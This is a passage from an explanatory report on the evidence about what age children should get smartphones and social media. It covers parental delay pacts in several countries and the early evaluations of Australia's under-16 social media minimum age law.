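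The model had a single predictor, so it didn't adjust for the child's current age, sex or family. It also seems to have included about 356 children, although only 257 had ever used social media and so had a starting age. If the researchers assigned the others a value for starting age, the result partly repeats the comparison between users and non-users. The paper presents the findings as support for delaying access, but a survey like this can't show whether an early start caused the anxiety.

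Other researchers have looked instead at the age when children got their first smartphone. Ran Barzilay, a child psychiatrist at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, and colleagues analysed data on more than 10,000 children from the same American project that Nagata and colleagues used for their study of eating disorders. Besides the higher odds of depression mentioned earlier, children who owned a smartphone at 12 had higher odds of obesity and short sleep. According to a summary from the American Academy of Pediatrics, among children who had a phone by 12, those who got it younger had higher rates of obesity and short sleep, but not of depression. If getting a phone earlier did more harm to mental health, one would expect them to have higher rates of depression too.

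The team also found that, among children who had no smartphone at 12, those who got one in the next year had 57% higher odds of clinical-level mental health problems by 13, according to epocrates' *Early adolescent smartphone ownership linked to depression, obesity, and sleep problems* (2025). In the team's follow-up of 1,959 teenagers who still had no phone at 13, the 1,230 who got one by 14 were not more likely to be depressed, but they were at greater risk of short sleep. Barzilay concluded in the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's announcement that getting a smartphone at 13 "appears safer" than getting one at 12 or earlier.

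He called this a cautious conclusion, with good reason. The studies used different measures, general mental health problems in one and depression in the other. The teenagers in the follow-up were also unusual because their parents had waited longer than most to give them a phone, which most American children have well before 13. Finding no link in a fairly small group does not show that the risk has gone.

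Owning a smartphone is also a poor measure of social media use. *Smartphone acquisition as an inflection point in early adolescence digital exposome* (Bren, Tran and colleagues, 2026) reports that 30% of the children without a smartphone at 12 already had a social media account. But compared with children who stayed without a phone, new owners had three times the odds of having an account at 13, and slightly more symptoms (about a tenth of a standard deviation). Having an account statistically explained 36% of the link between phones and symptoms, more than total screen time or watching videos and playing games in bed did. The researchers measured accounts and symptoms in the same survey, so they could not tell which came first.

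A smaller study by Xiaoran Sun, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and colleagues followed 263 Latino children from low-income families for five years. It found no significant relationship between the age at which children got a phone and their grades, sleep or depressive symptoms, according to Science News Explores' *New study links early smartphone ownership to health risks*. A study this size could easily miss a small effect, but it would probably have detected a large one.

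The most alarming results come from the Global Mind Project, an international survey run by the American organisation Sapien Labs. Young adults recall when they got their first smartphone and complete a questionnaire about their mental state. Thiagarajan, Newson and Swaminathan (2025), in *Protecting the Developing Mind in a Digital Age*, found that those who had a smartphone before 13 had poorer mental health between 18 and 24. A summary in IT-Online lists suicidal thoughts, aggression, detachment from reality and hallucinations among the symptoms most strongly linked to getting a smartphone early.

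The sample includes more than 100,000 people in dozens of countries, but its size does not fix the study's main problems. People may misremember how old they were when they got their first phone, and those who are struggling may be more likely to recall getting one early. Families that give a seven-year-old a smartphone also differ in many ways from those that wait until 14. Thiagarajan acknowledged in a press statement that other factors, including the pandemic, had contributed to young adults' poor mental health. MindSite News' *Avoid Giving Smartphones to Children Under 13, Research Suggests* (2025) reports that she still argued governments should not wait for proof.

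### The dispute over cause

Psychologists who know this evidence well still disagree about what it means. Jean Twenge of San Diego State University and Jonathan Haidt of New York University argue that social media is a major cause of the rise in depression among teenagers, especially girls, that began in the United States and several other countries in the early 2010s. Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, thinks the evidence is far too weak for that claim, as do Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, who led the British study of sensitive ages.

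Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small effect. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. Wearing glasses was more strongly linked to lower wellbeing. Twenge, Haidt and two colleagues replied the next year that this calculation mixed social media with television, and girls with boys. They also objected to judging an effect's importance by the percentage of variation it explains, and pointed out that heavy users were often about twice as likely as light users to be depressed or to have low wellbeing.

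Both sides can describe the same data correctly. Suppose half of a group are heavy users and half are light users, and high depressive symptoms affect 28% of the heavy users and 22% of the light users, the rates found in Melbourne. Hours of use would then explain only about 0.5% of the variation in who has high symptoms, which sounds negligible. But a million heavy users would include 60,000 more adolescents with high symptoms than a million light users would. A government could reasonably care about that number if social media is the cause.

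Odgers doubts that it is. Reviewing Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation* in *Nature* in 2024, she wrote that hundreds of researchers had looked for large effects and found links that were small, inconsistent or absent. When studies that follow young people over time do find a link, she argued, it is usually because those who already have mental health problems use social media more, or differently. She suggested that American teenagers had other reasons to be unhappy, including economic hardship, discrimination and gun violence. Haidt answered that none of these could explain why the trend began at about the same time in so many countries.

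In the British study, lower life satisfaction was followed by slightly more social media use at every age, as Odgers would expect. More use was also followed by lower satisfaction, but only at certain ages, and at those ages this link was several times as strong as the first. The National Academies' *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2024), a report from the main American scientific advisory body, also warns that influence may run in both directions.

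Haidt also argues that social media harms whole groups, because once most of a class is on an app, a child who stays off it loses company. Surveys of individuals can't settle this, because comparing users with non-users would underestimate the harm if both groups suffer. The unhappy non-users in the Adelaide study might be happier if none of their classmates had accounts. His argument is plausible, and it is a good reason to distinguish one family's decision to wait from a rule for everyone. But it means the case for a large effect depends heavily on the timing of national trends, and many other things were changing at the same time.

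Experiments have not resolved the dispute either. In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined the results of 27 experiments, most of which asked people to reduce their social media use, and found no reliable effect on mental health. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed breaks of a day or less, which may cause something like withdrawal, with longer breaks, which seemed to help. Most of the participants were students or other adults, so under either interpretation the experiments provide little evidence about 12-year-olds. A British trial with schoolchildren is meant to provide some of that evidence.

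Hours spent on social media may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Effects of Social Media Use on Youth and Adolescent Mental Health* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Greenshaw, 2025) summarised 43 reviews. Most reported a link between social media use and depression, anxiety or other problems, but the link was strongest for compulsive use and passive scrolling. Nearly all the studies of age count an hour spent arranging to meet friends the same as an hour spent looking at strangers' bodies.

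### Whether risk falls sharply at any age

None of these studies identifies an age at which social media becomes safe. The clearest drop in the link is among British boys, from −0.18 at 15 to 0.02 at 16, with intervals that do not overlap. On its own, this would support a minimum age of 16, but girls show no such drop, and the Melbourne study did not find that boys were at greatest risk at 14 and 15. The British survey also switched from a children's questionnaire to an adult one at 16. The researchers found no clear difference between the two, but their check relied on the few participants who had answered the wrong version for their age. The link also returns for both sexes at 19, which is older than any proposed minimum age.

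The evidence for 13 as a cutoff is weaker. Barzilay's conclusion is about smartphones rather than social media, and it depends on comparing two different groups of children. In the Global Mind Project, scores were steadily worse the younger people were when they got a phone, a pattern that gives no special reason to draw the line at 13.

To find a threshold, researchers would need to follow thousands of children who opened their first account at each age from about 10 to 16, alongside similar children who waited. No one has done this. The existing studies best support a modest concern about heavy use at 11 to 13, especially among girls. That is a reason to start later than 11 or 12, but it doesn't help a government choose between 14, 15 and 16. There is hardly any evidence about children under 11, who are often the ones asking for a first phone, because few of them were heavy users when researchers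 collected the data.

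## Parents who set their own age, alone or by agreement

Research gives no clear answer, so many parents choose a starting age themselves. Some join a delay agreement, in which parents, often of children in the same school year, promise to withhold smartphones or social media until an agreed age. Most of these agreements focus on smartphones, because carrying one makes social media available all day. But a child without a smartphone can still open TikTok on a tablet or a chatbot on the family laptop.

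### Why it is hard to wait alone

*Waarom een smartphone kan wachten* ("Why a smartphone can wait"), by Craeynest and Pessemier, describes how Lies Craeynest, a Belgian mother, gave her son a smartphone on his twelfth birthday, during the first Covid lockdown. She had doubts, but all the other children his age were getting one before secondary school. Parents in Poblenou, a neighbourhood of Barcelona, have complained of the same custom in an account published by Cristianisme i Justícia, a Jesuit study centre. They say there is an entrenched social consensus that children get a smartphone when they move to secondary school.

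Such a custom can persist even if most parents dislike it. Suppose all 25 families in a class would like to wait until 14, but each will wait only if at least ten others do, because no parent wants their child to be left out. If nobody is waiting, every family buys a phone because it would be alone in holding out, but if all 25 are waiting, they keep waiting. Both outcomes are stable because no family wants to change its decision on its own.

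The table shows what happens in between.

| Families waiting | Others a waiting family can count | Others a family with a phone can count | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | Nobody starts to wait |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | The nine give in |
| 10 | 9 | 10 | It depends who moves first |
| 11 | 10 | 11 | The other 14 join |
| 25 | 24 | – | Everybody keeps waiting |

When ten families are waiting, each has only nine others with it, one fewer than it wants, and is ready to give in. Each of the other 15 sees ten families waiting, which is just enough for it to join. One more family would therefore bring in the whole class, but if one dropped out, the rest would give in too. Real families differ more than this, but the class doesn't have to be unanimous. If five families would buy a phone regardless, the other 20 could still all wait, because each would have 19 others waiting with it.

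A pledge that takes effect only once enough families have signed removes the risk of going first. In this class the threshold would have to be 11 signatures, so that each family that signed was joined by ten others.

The best evidence that social media can trap people in this way comes from an experiment by the economists Leonardo Bursztyn, Benjamin Handel and colleagues, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up an app for four weeks. If everyone else stayed on, users wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid $28 to have everyone at their university, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. Fear of missing out was part of the reason many students used an app they would have preferred not to exist.

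These were young adults deciding for themselves about a single month, so the result may not apply to parents deciding for a ten-year-old. The evidence on parents is mostly anecdotal. "No one wants to be the first person who says it," a mother of three told KARE 11, a Minneapolis television station, in 2017. In Wilmette, a suburb of Chicago, another mother found she was in the majority as soon as she started talking about the subject, according to The Record North Shore (2024). If her experience is typical, some parents are giving in to pressure they overestimate, and counting the families who want to wait would help.

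### The pledges and their ages

Jonathan Haidt is the best-known advocate of fixed ages. In *The Anxious Generation* he recommends no smartphone before high school, which American children start at about 14, and no social media before 16. He thinks smartphones harm children by taking time from friends and play, cutting into sleep, breaking up attention and encouraging addiction. He sets a later age for social media because he wants children to get through the most vulnerable part of puberty before they face constant comparison with others and feeds chosen by an algorithm. He also wants parents to act together, since a child who waits alone suffers socially.

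The British study of sensitive ages gives his argument about puberty some support, but he chose 14 partly because American children change schools at that age. A British child who waits until 14 will spend about three years at secondary school without a smartphone.

**Wait Until 8th**, the main American pledge, began with a few parents in Texas. Parents who sign promise not to give their child a smartphone until at least the end of eighth grade, at 13 or 14. They may buy a basic phone for calls and texts. The promise binds them only if at least ten families in the child's grade at the same school sign, according to Wait Until 8th's *Delay the Smartphone* (2024). The organisers then email those families a list of the others who have signed. Each July they move every pledge up a grade, according to Wait Until 8th's *Local Chapters*.

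By February 2026 the campaign had more than 145,000 pledges. In Wilmette, the number of families who had signed grew from about 100 to 550 in a year. Nobody seems to have checked how many parents kept their pledges, but signing one may still help parents say no. In The New York Times' *The parents pledging to keep kids phone-free*, one mother said that when her children begged for phones, she could answer that the family had signed and was sticking to it.

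Some schools have written their own versions. Prizmah (2024), a network of Jewish day schools, has circulated one that asks parents to delay TikTok and Snapchat on any device. It allows children to watch YouTube on a shared or supervised family device but not on their own phones.

**Smartphone Free Childhood** started in Britain in February 2024, when Daisy Greenwell wrote on Instagram that she did not want her eight-year-old to have a smartphone but felt trapped by what other families were doing. A WhatsApp group for parents who agreed with her reached its limit of 1,023 members within a day. The movement's Parent Pact, launched that September, asks parents to wait until their children are at least 14 for a smartphone and 16 for social media. The pact has no minimum number of signatures, although the movement's early guide advised organisers to aim for at least ten children. Parents can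 see live counts of signatures for their child's class and school.

*Smartphones and children's mental health* (Veramendi, 2026) reports that more than 165,000 parents at over 15,600 schools had signed the pact by early 2026. The number of schools makes the pact look more widespread than it is, because a school counts even if it has only one signature. At the typical school with any signatures, only about 2% of families had signed. In England, 372 of roughly 16,700 state primary schools had reached 20%.

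The movement's ages are less rigid than the pledge suggests. Smartphone Free Childhood's *The solution* calls its approach "balance, not banning" and proposes stages: usually no phone before 11, a simple phone from 11 to 14, a smartphone with parental controls from 14 to 16, and fuller access after that. Axios' *Inside the growing screen-free childhood movement* (2026) reports that the group also works with parents who want smaller steps. The group's scientific case for 14 was weak at first, because its *How to make a parent pact* (2024) relied on the Sapien Labs survey, which gives no special reason to choose 14.

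**Kids Unplugged**, the Belgian movement, followed the British example. When her daughter was almost ten, Craeynest expected her to ask for a phone within a year, and wrote to the parents in her daughter's class. Two of them joined her, and in December 2024 they launched a website urging parents not to give smartphones for Christmas. The founders present delaying smartphones as a new shared norm, and their book gives separate advice for ages 12 to 14, 14 to 16 and over 16. A similar pact in the Netherlands sets the age for a smartphone at 14. Parents of more than 24,000 children had signed it by May 2025, according to NL Times' *More parents sign pact not to allow smartphones for kids under 14* (2025).

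**Adolescencia Libre de Móviles** ("Mobile-Free Adolescence") grew out of the discontent in Poblenou in late 2023, before the British movement, and thousands of families across Spain joined. It asks parents to wait until 16 or later to give their children a smartphone. The parents in Poblenou relied on mental health experts, who said younger teenagers were not mature enough to handle pornography, violence and bullying on social media, according to El Cronista's *Las familias buscan medidas para retrasar la compra del primer móvil*. Families can check whether others at their school have joined the national pact, according to a letter to parents from CRA Alto Gállego (2026), a Spanish school.

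Some local groups have adapted the national movement's age. In April 2026, parents' associations in the Pla district of Mallorca agreed on a voluntary commitment to delay children's first mobile phone until at least the second year of secondary school, when pupils are 13 or 14. Socies (2026), in *The AFAs of Pla de Mallorca unite to delay the first mobile*, reports that the national movement inspired them, although it sets a higher age. Agreement among families matters more for making a child feel less excluded than the age they choose.

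### What happened at English schools where many parents signed

Veramendi, an economist at Royal Holloway, University of London, believes his study is the first to measure the effects of a coordinated delay. It compares 329 English primary schools where at least a fifth of families had signed the British pact by June 2026 with schools where fewer than 5% had.

The two groups were very different to begin with. In the high-signing schools, 10.5% of pupils received free school meals, a common measure of poverty, compared with 26.0% in the low-signing schools. Veramendi therefore matched each high-signing school with three low-signing schools that were similar in size, poverty and earlier mental health records, and compared how the groups changed after the movement began in February 2024.

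Schools recorded about 8% fewer pupils with social, emotional or mental health needs than the trend in matched schools would predict. Disability benefit claims for local children with psychiatric conditions were about 6% lower. Needs and claims were rising across the country, so these figures mainly reflect a slower rise. The 8% difference is 2.9 pupils per 1,000, or about one child in a primary school of 400.

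Several checks support the idea that the pact contributed to the fall in claims. The differences were larger where more parents had signed. Claims fell by about 9% among children aged 5 to 10, but by no more than half as much among those aged 11 to 15, most of whom already had phones. Records of autism, which a phone should not affect, hardly changed, nor did depression among local adults.

The size of the result is harder to believe. If a quarter of the families at these schools signed and only their children benefited, needs among those children would have to fall by about a third to produce an 8% fall across the whole school. Many of those children were too young to have a phone anyway. Veramendi responds that signatures understate how many families wait. At Cunningham Hill Junior School in St Albans, only about 38% had signed, but the share of final-year pupils with a smartphone fell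 from 75% to 12% within a year, and then to 3%, according to the headteacher.

That explains some of the problem, but parents who organise a pact may also change bedtimes, arrange more outdoor play or see their children's difficulties differently. The last is a particular concern because parents fill in the benefit claims. Veramendi accepts that engaged parents might have affected the results in other ways, but points out that to explain them, these efforts would have had to start when the movement did and affect mainly younger children and only some conditions. His other statistical methods found a smaller fall in recorded needs, of 1.7 to 2.0 pupils per 1,000.

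The study provides stronger evidence that parents can change when children get smartphones than that the change improves mental health. It provides little evidence about social media, because most of the children were too young for the social media part of the pledge to make a difference. It also cannot show what would happen in poor areas, where few parents have signed the pledge.

### Parents who say yes earlier

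Many parents give their child a smartphone before the age of 13. In May 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,054 parents of children aged 12 or under. Among parents of 11- and 12-year-olds, 57% said the child had a smartphone, compared with 29% of parents of 8- to 10-year-olds. Across the whole sample, 85% of parents said their child watched YouTube, but far fewer said the child used TikTok (15%), Snapchat (8%) or Instagram (5%). Parents seem to decide separately about phones, video sites and social media accounts. Income also seems to matter, since phone owners in the American study of eating disorders more often came from poorer homes.

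Parents most often allow a phone so that they can reach their child easily, a reason given by about nine in ten of the parents in Pew's survey whose child had one. For a family with grandparents abroad, or a child who moves between separated parents, a messaging app may be the easiest way to keep in touch. Friends use the same apps to arrange football games and birthday parties, so a parent who refuses them may protect the child from a feed but also cause the child to miss invitations. Even Wait Until 8th acknowledges, in its template letter to other parents, that an early phone works for some families.

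The case for starting earlier is stronger for children who have few friends nearby or who belong to a minority. A gay 13-year-old in a small town, or a child with a rare illness, may not know anyone in the same position. The US Surgeon General's 2023 advisory on social media was mostly a warning, but it noted that online communities can support young people who are often marginalised, including sexual and gender minorities. Seven in ten adolescent girls of colour reported seeing positive content about their race. This evidence is about adolescents, so it is a better reason not to make every child wait until 16 than to give a child an account at nine. Smartphone Free Childhood's 2024 guide made an exception for some children with special needs who require a phone.

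Other parents want their child to learn while an adult can still help. A ten-year-old will usually let a parent sit alongside and explain why a stranger's friendly message might be dangerous, but may be much less willing to listen at 16. Critics of the Dutch pact similarly argue that children should learn to use phones responsibly. Belgium's Superior Health Council (2025), which advises the government, favours gradual introduction. Most of its experts opposed a general ban on smartphones before 13 because they thought the evidence was insufficient and the practical problems large, but many of them still wanted to limit social media before that age as a precaution.

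Craeynest had tried to guide her son by talking to him about balance, keeping the phone out of his bedroom at night, and using Google's Family Link to limit his screen time and approve his apps. On his thirteenth birthday, Google emailed him to ask whether he still wanted his parents' supervision, because 13 is the age of digital consent in Belgium, and he chose to end it. Her experience shows the risk of relying on a company's tools, and of letting supervision end at 13, when her son was just reaching the years in which he might need it most.

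Some parents also allow an account because they expect the child to open one anyway. A child who uses an app secretly can't easily tell a parent about a threatening message without admitting to the account. Children with permission may also keep quiet. According to the Dutch government announcement *Kinderen krijgen steeds jonger een smartphone* (Rijksoverheid, 2026), half of children sometimes see messages that frighten or sadden them, and shame or fear of an angry reaction can stop them from telling their parents. Parents who don't allow early access can still reduce that fear by promising not to punish a child who asks for help.

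These reasons justify some kinds of use much better than others. Wanting a child to call a grandmother is a good reason for a messaging app on a shared tablet, but those calls don't require a public profile or an endless feed of videos from strangers. A parent who thinks a 12-year-old should learn gradually might also find the British movement's simple phone a reasonable place to start.

### Limits and guidance at home

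Researchers usually divide what parents do into restriction, such as time limits and bans on certain apps, and active guidance, such as discussing what a child sees. Most parents plan to combine the two. In a small survey of 216 parents by the Dutch television programme Pointer (2024), about 71% planned to talk with their child about responsible social media use, 62% planned to use parental controls, and 32% said they would read the child's private messages.

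In a 2017 study of 6,400 parents of 6- to 14-year-olds in eight European countries, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics and colleagues compared restricting children's internet use with enabling it. Children whose parents restricted them more faced fewer risks online but also took up fewer opportunities, such as learning, creating things and talking to friends. Children whose parents did more to enable use, through encouragement, advice and safety tools, had more opportunities and faced more risks.

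Children can encounter a risk online without being harmed. A child who receives an unpleasant message, blocks the sender and tells a parent may be better prepared for the next one. Livingstone and colleagues thought that parental guidance might limit harm in this way, but their survey did not measure harm well enough to show it. They also found that parents favoured restriction when either parent or child had weaker digital skills, so restriction may keep some vulnerable children safe while leaving them less prepared for later risks.

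An earlier review by Kevin Collier and colleagues (2016) combined 57 studies, many of them about television. Restriction was associated with slightly less media use, and active discussion with slightly less aggression and substance use. Simply watching together was associated with more media use, which suggests that an adult's presence helps little without discussion.

All these links were small, and cause could run either way. A mother may set strict limits because her daughter already uses TikTok until two in the morning, which would make limits appear to go with heavy use. Parents who talk patiently about apps probably talk patiently about other things too, which could explain some of the links. The research gives parents no good reason to choose between limits and conversation. Parents who keep phones out of the bedroom can still discuss what happened on them during the day, and a child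 may accept the rule more readily after hearing the reason for it.

The research is less helpful on what age to start. Researchers have mostly compared the styles of parents whose children already use the internet. They have not compared 11-year-olds who use Instagram with their parents' guidance to 11-year-olds whose parents made them wait, which is the choice parents face.

### How well parents can judge

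One argument for leaving the decision to parents is that they know their own child. A mother can tell whether her son ignores teasing or lies awake over it, whether he stops a game when asked, and whether his friends are kind. No law can take such things into account. Parents can also change their minds. Craeynest, who allowed her daughter two hours of tablet time a week, noticed that videos of young gymnasts were changing how the girl saw her own body, and she could act on that even though a national survey would never record it.

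Parents know much less about the services. When Craeynest let her son play Fortnite at ten, neither she nor his friends' parents knew that the game had an age rating of 12. A survey by the phone company Orange Belgium (2025) found that eight in ten Belgian parents did not know where to turn for help with a child's first smartphone. Orange had an interest in that result because it was launching an advice platform, but 42% of the parents in Pew's survey also said they could do better at managing screen time.

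They may also overestimate how much their children tell them. In another Pew survey, of 1,391 American teenagers and their parents in autumn 2024, 80% of parents felt very comfortable talking about their teenager's mental health, compared with 52% of the teenagers. Among those who worried about teenagers' mental health, 44% of parents and 22% of teenagers named social media as the biggest negative influence.

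Parents differ in how much time and authority they have to supervise their children. A parent who works evenings can't sit beside a child on Instagram, and one who shares custody may find different rules in the other home. *One in three parents has difficulty managing their children's use of screens*, in The Brussels Times, reports a survey in which a third of parents had this difficulty and screens caused conflict in 28% of households. "Safe if supervised" is therefore a much more realistic standard for some families than for others, and the children who most need supervision may be the least likely to get it.

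Even a well-informed parent with plenty of time doesn't decide freely if every other child in the class has an account. This weakens the usual contrast between parental choice and a common rule. A delay agreement gives parents an option that none of them has alone, and a family with good reasons for an early start can decline to sign. But someone has to organise the agreement, and Veramendi reports that success usually takes at least one determined parent and that many attempts fail. An agreement made in a primary school class must also hold after the children move to a larger school, where most of the other families never signed and parents rarely meet.

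Some of the organisers have concluded that agreements are not enough. Jahangir (2026) reports in *Europe Wants Platforms to Prove They Are Safe for Children* that in July 2026 the Belgian and Spanish movements called for platforms to have no access to children under 16 until independent experts had shown the platforms to be safe. Craeynest compared social media to toys, medicines and food, which she said would be taken off the market if they caused similar harm.

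## Australia's minimum age of 16

Australia was the first country to set a minimum age for social media that parents cannot override. Its parliament passed the Online Safety Amendment (Social Media Minimum Age) Act on 29 November 2024. Since 10 December 2025, companies have had to keep children under 16 from holding accounts on the main social media services.

### What the Act requires

eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the first report in a two-year evaluation of the law by Australia's online safety regulator, lists ten services that the regulator thinks the Act covers: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The regulator decided that Messenger, Discord, Roblox and YouTube Kids fall outside it. No chatbot is on the list, so the Act does not stop a ten-year-old from using ChatGPT.

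Companies must take "reasonable steps" to find and close under-16s' accounts, stop children from opening new ones and deal with attempts to get around the rules. The Act lets companies choose the technology, but eSafety told them that asking users to type in their age is not enough on its own. The Act forbids companies to make an identity document the only way to prove age. They should also let people appeal if a check gets their age wrong.

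A company that fails in this duty can be fined up to 150,000 penalty units, but children and parents face no penalty. Most sources convert the maximum fine to A$49.5 million, while The Educator's *Research challenges narrative behind under-16 social media ban* gives A$54.6 million. The figures imply units worth A$330 and A$364, so the value of a unit probably changed.

The duty applies only to accounts, so a 12-year-old can still watch YouTube without logging in. However, parental controls that depend on the child's account no longer apply.

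### Why 16, and why parents have no say

The law began in South Australia, where Premier Peter Malinauskas took up the issue after his wife asked him to read Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*. His draft law would have barred children under 14 and let 14- and 15-year-olds join with a parent's consent. In June 2024, federal opposition leader Peter Dutton promised a ban for under-16s. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's government then also adopted 16, without an exception for parental consent.

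The government argued that children are past the most vulnerable part of adolescence by 16. The British study of sensitive ages gives this some support for boys, but the Melbourne study found the largest differences at 12 and 13. Sixteen was also a familiar threshold because, in most Australian states, it is the age of consent and the age when teenagers can get a learner's driving licence.

Ministers wanted to put the responsibility on companies and relieve parents of the pressure to give in. Parents who organise delay agreements make much the same argument, but those agreements are voluntary. Just before the law took effect, only 22.6% of the parents in eSafety's survey said they felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed, but 68.6% at least somewhat supported the age restrictions, so many must have had other reasons for wanting them.

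A group of 140 experts on child welfare and technology signed an open letter against the plan. Parliament spent little time on the objections. A Senate committee later gave the public one day to comment and received about 15,000 submissions.

### How companies check age

The cheapest way to check age is to ask for a date of birth, but a child can enter a false one. Companies can also infer age from behaviour. For example, software might detect that an account's owner posts about turning 14 or mostly talks to other 14-year-olds. This requires nothing from the user, but it works poorly when an account is new or has few posts.

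Face estimation uses a program trained on photographs of people whose ages are known to estimate a user's age from a selfie. The program doesn't need to identify the user, but it can't reliably distinguish a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old. An identity document is much more precise, although a child can borrow one, and many people dislike giving a copy to a social media company. Some newer systems can prove a user's age without revealing the document.

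Children have mostly encountered the weaker age checks. Barnes, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing early effects of Australia’s Social Media Minimum Age Act*, asked 14- and 15-year-olds who were still using the covered services what checks they had seen. Of these, 39% had been asked their age, 27% had been asked for a selfie and 11% had been asked for a photo of an official document. Another 13% reported being asked for a parent's permission, which has no effect under the Act.

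eSafety's survey of 10- to 15-year-olds allows a rough estimate of how often age checks wrongly pass a child as 16. Of the 357 children who still had an account three months after the law took effect, 18.2%, or about 65, said an age check had got their age wrong. About 156 children said they had lost an account because of the law. If no child belonged to both groups and every lost account followed a check, checks would have wrongly passed 65 of 221 children, or about three in ten. Neither assumption is quite right, and the survey did not report the figure for 15-year-olds separately.

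The rate should be higher for children close to 16. Suppose face estimates are correct on average but vary around the true age with a standard deviation of one year. The one-year figure is an assumption. The table shows how many people out of 100 would pass.

| True age | Pass if the estimate must be at least 16 | Pass if the estimate must be at least 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 13½ | 1 | 0 |
| 14½ | 7 | 1 |
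| 15½ | 31 | 7 |
| 16½ | 69 | 31 |
| 17½ | 93 | 69 |

A company can catch more 15-year-olds by requiring an estimated age of 17, but it would block 69 of every 100 people aged 16½ until they proved their age in another way. An age-estimation program with smaller errors would catch more 15-year-olds and block fewer people aged 16½.

Repeated attempts make the check much weaker. If each selfie gave an independent estimate, a 15½-year-old with a 31% chance of passing would have a 67% chance of passing at least once in three tries. The real figure would be lower because selfies of the same face tend to produce similar estimates, though a child might get a different estimate by changing the lighting or putting on make-up. Bloomberg's *Meta, TikTok Flagged for Potential Breaches of Australia Ban* (2026) reports that the regulator found that some services let children repeat a check until they passed.

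### What happened to accounts and use

The evaluation by the regulator, eSafety, has the largest sample so far. eSafety surveyed 4,121 children aged 10 to 16, each with one parent, in November and December 2025, and surveyed about a quarter of them again in March and April 2026. It analysed the answers of the 803 who were still under 16.

The share of children with their own account on at least one covered service fell from 52.4% to 42.1%. Account ownership fell most on YouTube, from 33.2% to 23.3%, and also fell on TikTok and Snapchat. The changes on Instagram and Facebook were too small to rule out chance. About seven in ten children who had an account before the law still had one afterward.

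Most of the remaining account holders had not needed to trick anyone. Half said a service had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37.1% had an account that listed them as 16 or over. Only 10.9% said a parent had helped them get around the rules, and 7.4% had used a VPN, a tool that can make a user appear to be in another country.

Use fell less than account ownership did. The share of children who had used any covered service in the previous four weeks fell from 85.9% to 81.5%. This measure includes a lot of viewing that the law allows, though news reports often cite figures like it as evidence that the ban has failed. At the follow-up, 73.6% of the children had used YouTube, which anyone can watch without an account. That was more than twice the share for any other service. Still, the children used social media about as often as before, and around three in five used it at least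 daily.

The survey had no comparison group of similar children who weren't covered by the law. Children usually use social media more as they get older, so without the law the figures might have risen slightly over those four months. The law's true effect could therefore be a little larger than the fall the survey measured.

Barnes and colleagues tried to solve this problem in a study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal. They surveyed 436 adolescents aged 12 to 16 before the law took effect, and 408 of them again about three months afterwards.

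| Age at follow-up | Used social media daily, before | Used social media daily, after | Used a covered service in the past week, before | Used a covered service in the past week, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | 51% | 49% | 95% | 86% |
| 14–15 | 78% | 69% | 98% | 89% |
| 16 and over | 80% | 89% | 100% | 96% |

The main analysis used a regression discontinuity design, comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over it. A few months' difference in age should have little effect on how much teenagers use social media, so a sudden jump in use at 16 would suggest that the law was reducing use among younger teenagers. This design needs many people close to the cutoff, and for daily use the study had only 49 below it and 38 above.

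The estimated difference in daily use was 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −92 to 83, which covers almost every possible result. Barnes and colleagues found "insufficient evidence" of an effect and acknowledge that their study was too small. Their finding therefore doesn't show that the law had no effect.

The simpler comparison in the table is more informative. Daily use fell by 9 points among 14- and 15-year-olds and rose by 9 points among those aged 16 and over. The younger group also reported about 15 minutes less social media use a day. This pattern is consistent with the law having some effect. But the older group had only 100 members, and other things change at 16, such as learning to drive or leaving school. Two-thirds of the sample lived in New South Wales, and the researchers recruited partly through social media advertisements, which may have attracted families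 who were especially interested in the subject.

A third study, by researchers at James Cook University and Deakin University, appeared in *JAMA Pediatrics* in December 2026. According to Xinhua's *Australian teens report little change in social media use after under-16 ban* (2026), the researchers surveyed 136 teenagers aged 14 and 15 in July, seven months after the law took effect. Of these, 57 had lost an account and 60 had been asked to verify their age, but 105 had kept or created at least one account, so at least 26 must have lost one account and still had another.

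Their daily use was similar to that of a different group of teenagers surveyed in February 2024, almost two years before the law began, so the comparison can't separate the law's effect from other changes since then. The count of 105, which doesn't depend on that comparison, suggests that weak enforcement was still a problem in July, at least among the oldest children the law covers.

Meta says it removed more than 1.5 million accounts between December 2025 and November 2026 (Smalley, *Under pressure from Australia, Meta says it has removed 1.5 million under-16*, 2026). About 1,059,000 were on Instagram and 477,000 on Facebook (GeekRadar, *Meta blocked access to 1.5 million accounts under Australia’s under-16 rule*, 2026).

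The removal figures count accounts, not children. Australia has roughly two million children aged 10 to 15, and 21.6% of those in eSafety's survey had an Instagram account they were using before the law. If that share holds nationally, about 430,000 children had one, fewer than half the number of Instagram accounts Meta removed. Some children have several accounts, and some reopen them after a removal. Some of the removed accounts may also have been dormant or belonged to older people. GeekRadar notes that Meta did not publish the number of people affected or how often its age assessments were wrong. The large number of removals is therefore compatible with surveys in which most children still have an account.

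### Where children went, and what parents knew

Some children moved to services the law doesn't cover. In eSafety's survey, the share who used messaging services at least daily rose from 40.5% to 52.3%. Pinterest also gained users, and children played online games slightly more often. They did not report using AI chatbots more often, so there is no sign yet that the law has led them to replace social media with chatbots.

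In the BMJ study, many more teenagers thought they were spending more time outdoors since the law began than thought they were spending less. More also said their use of AI companions had fallen than said it had risen. These are impressions rather than measurements, and some come from teenagers over 16, whose accounts the law did not affect.

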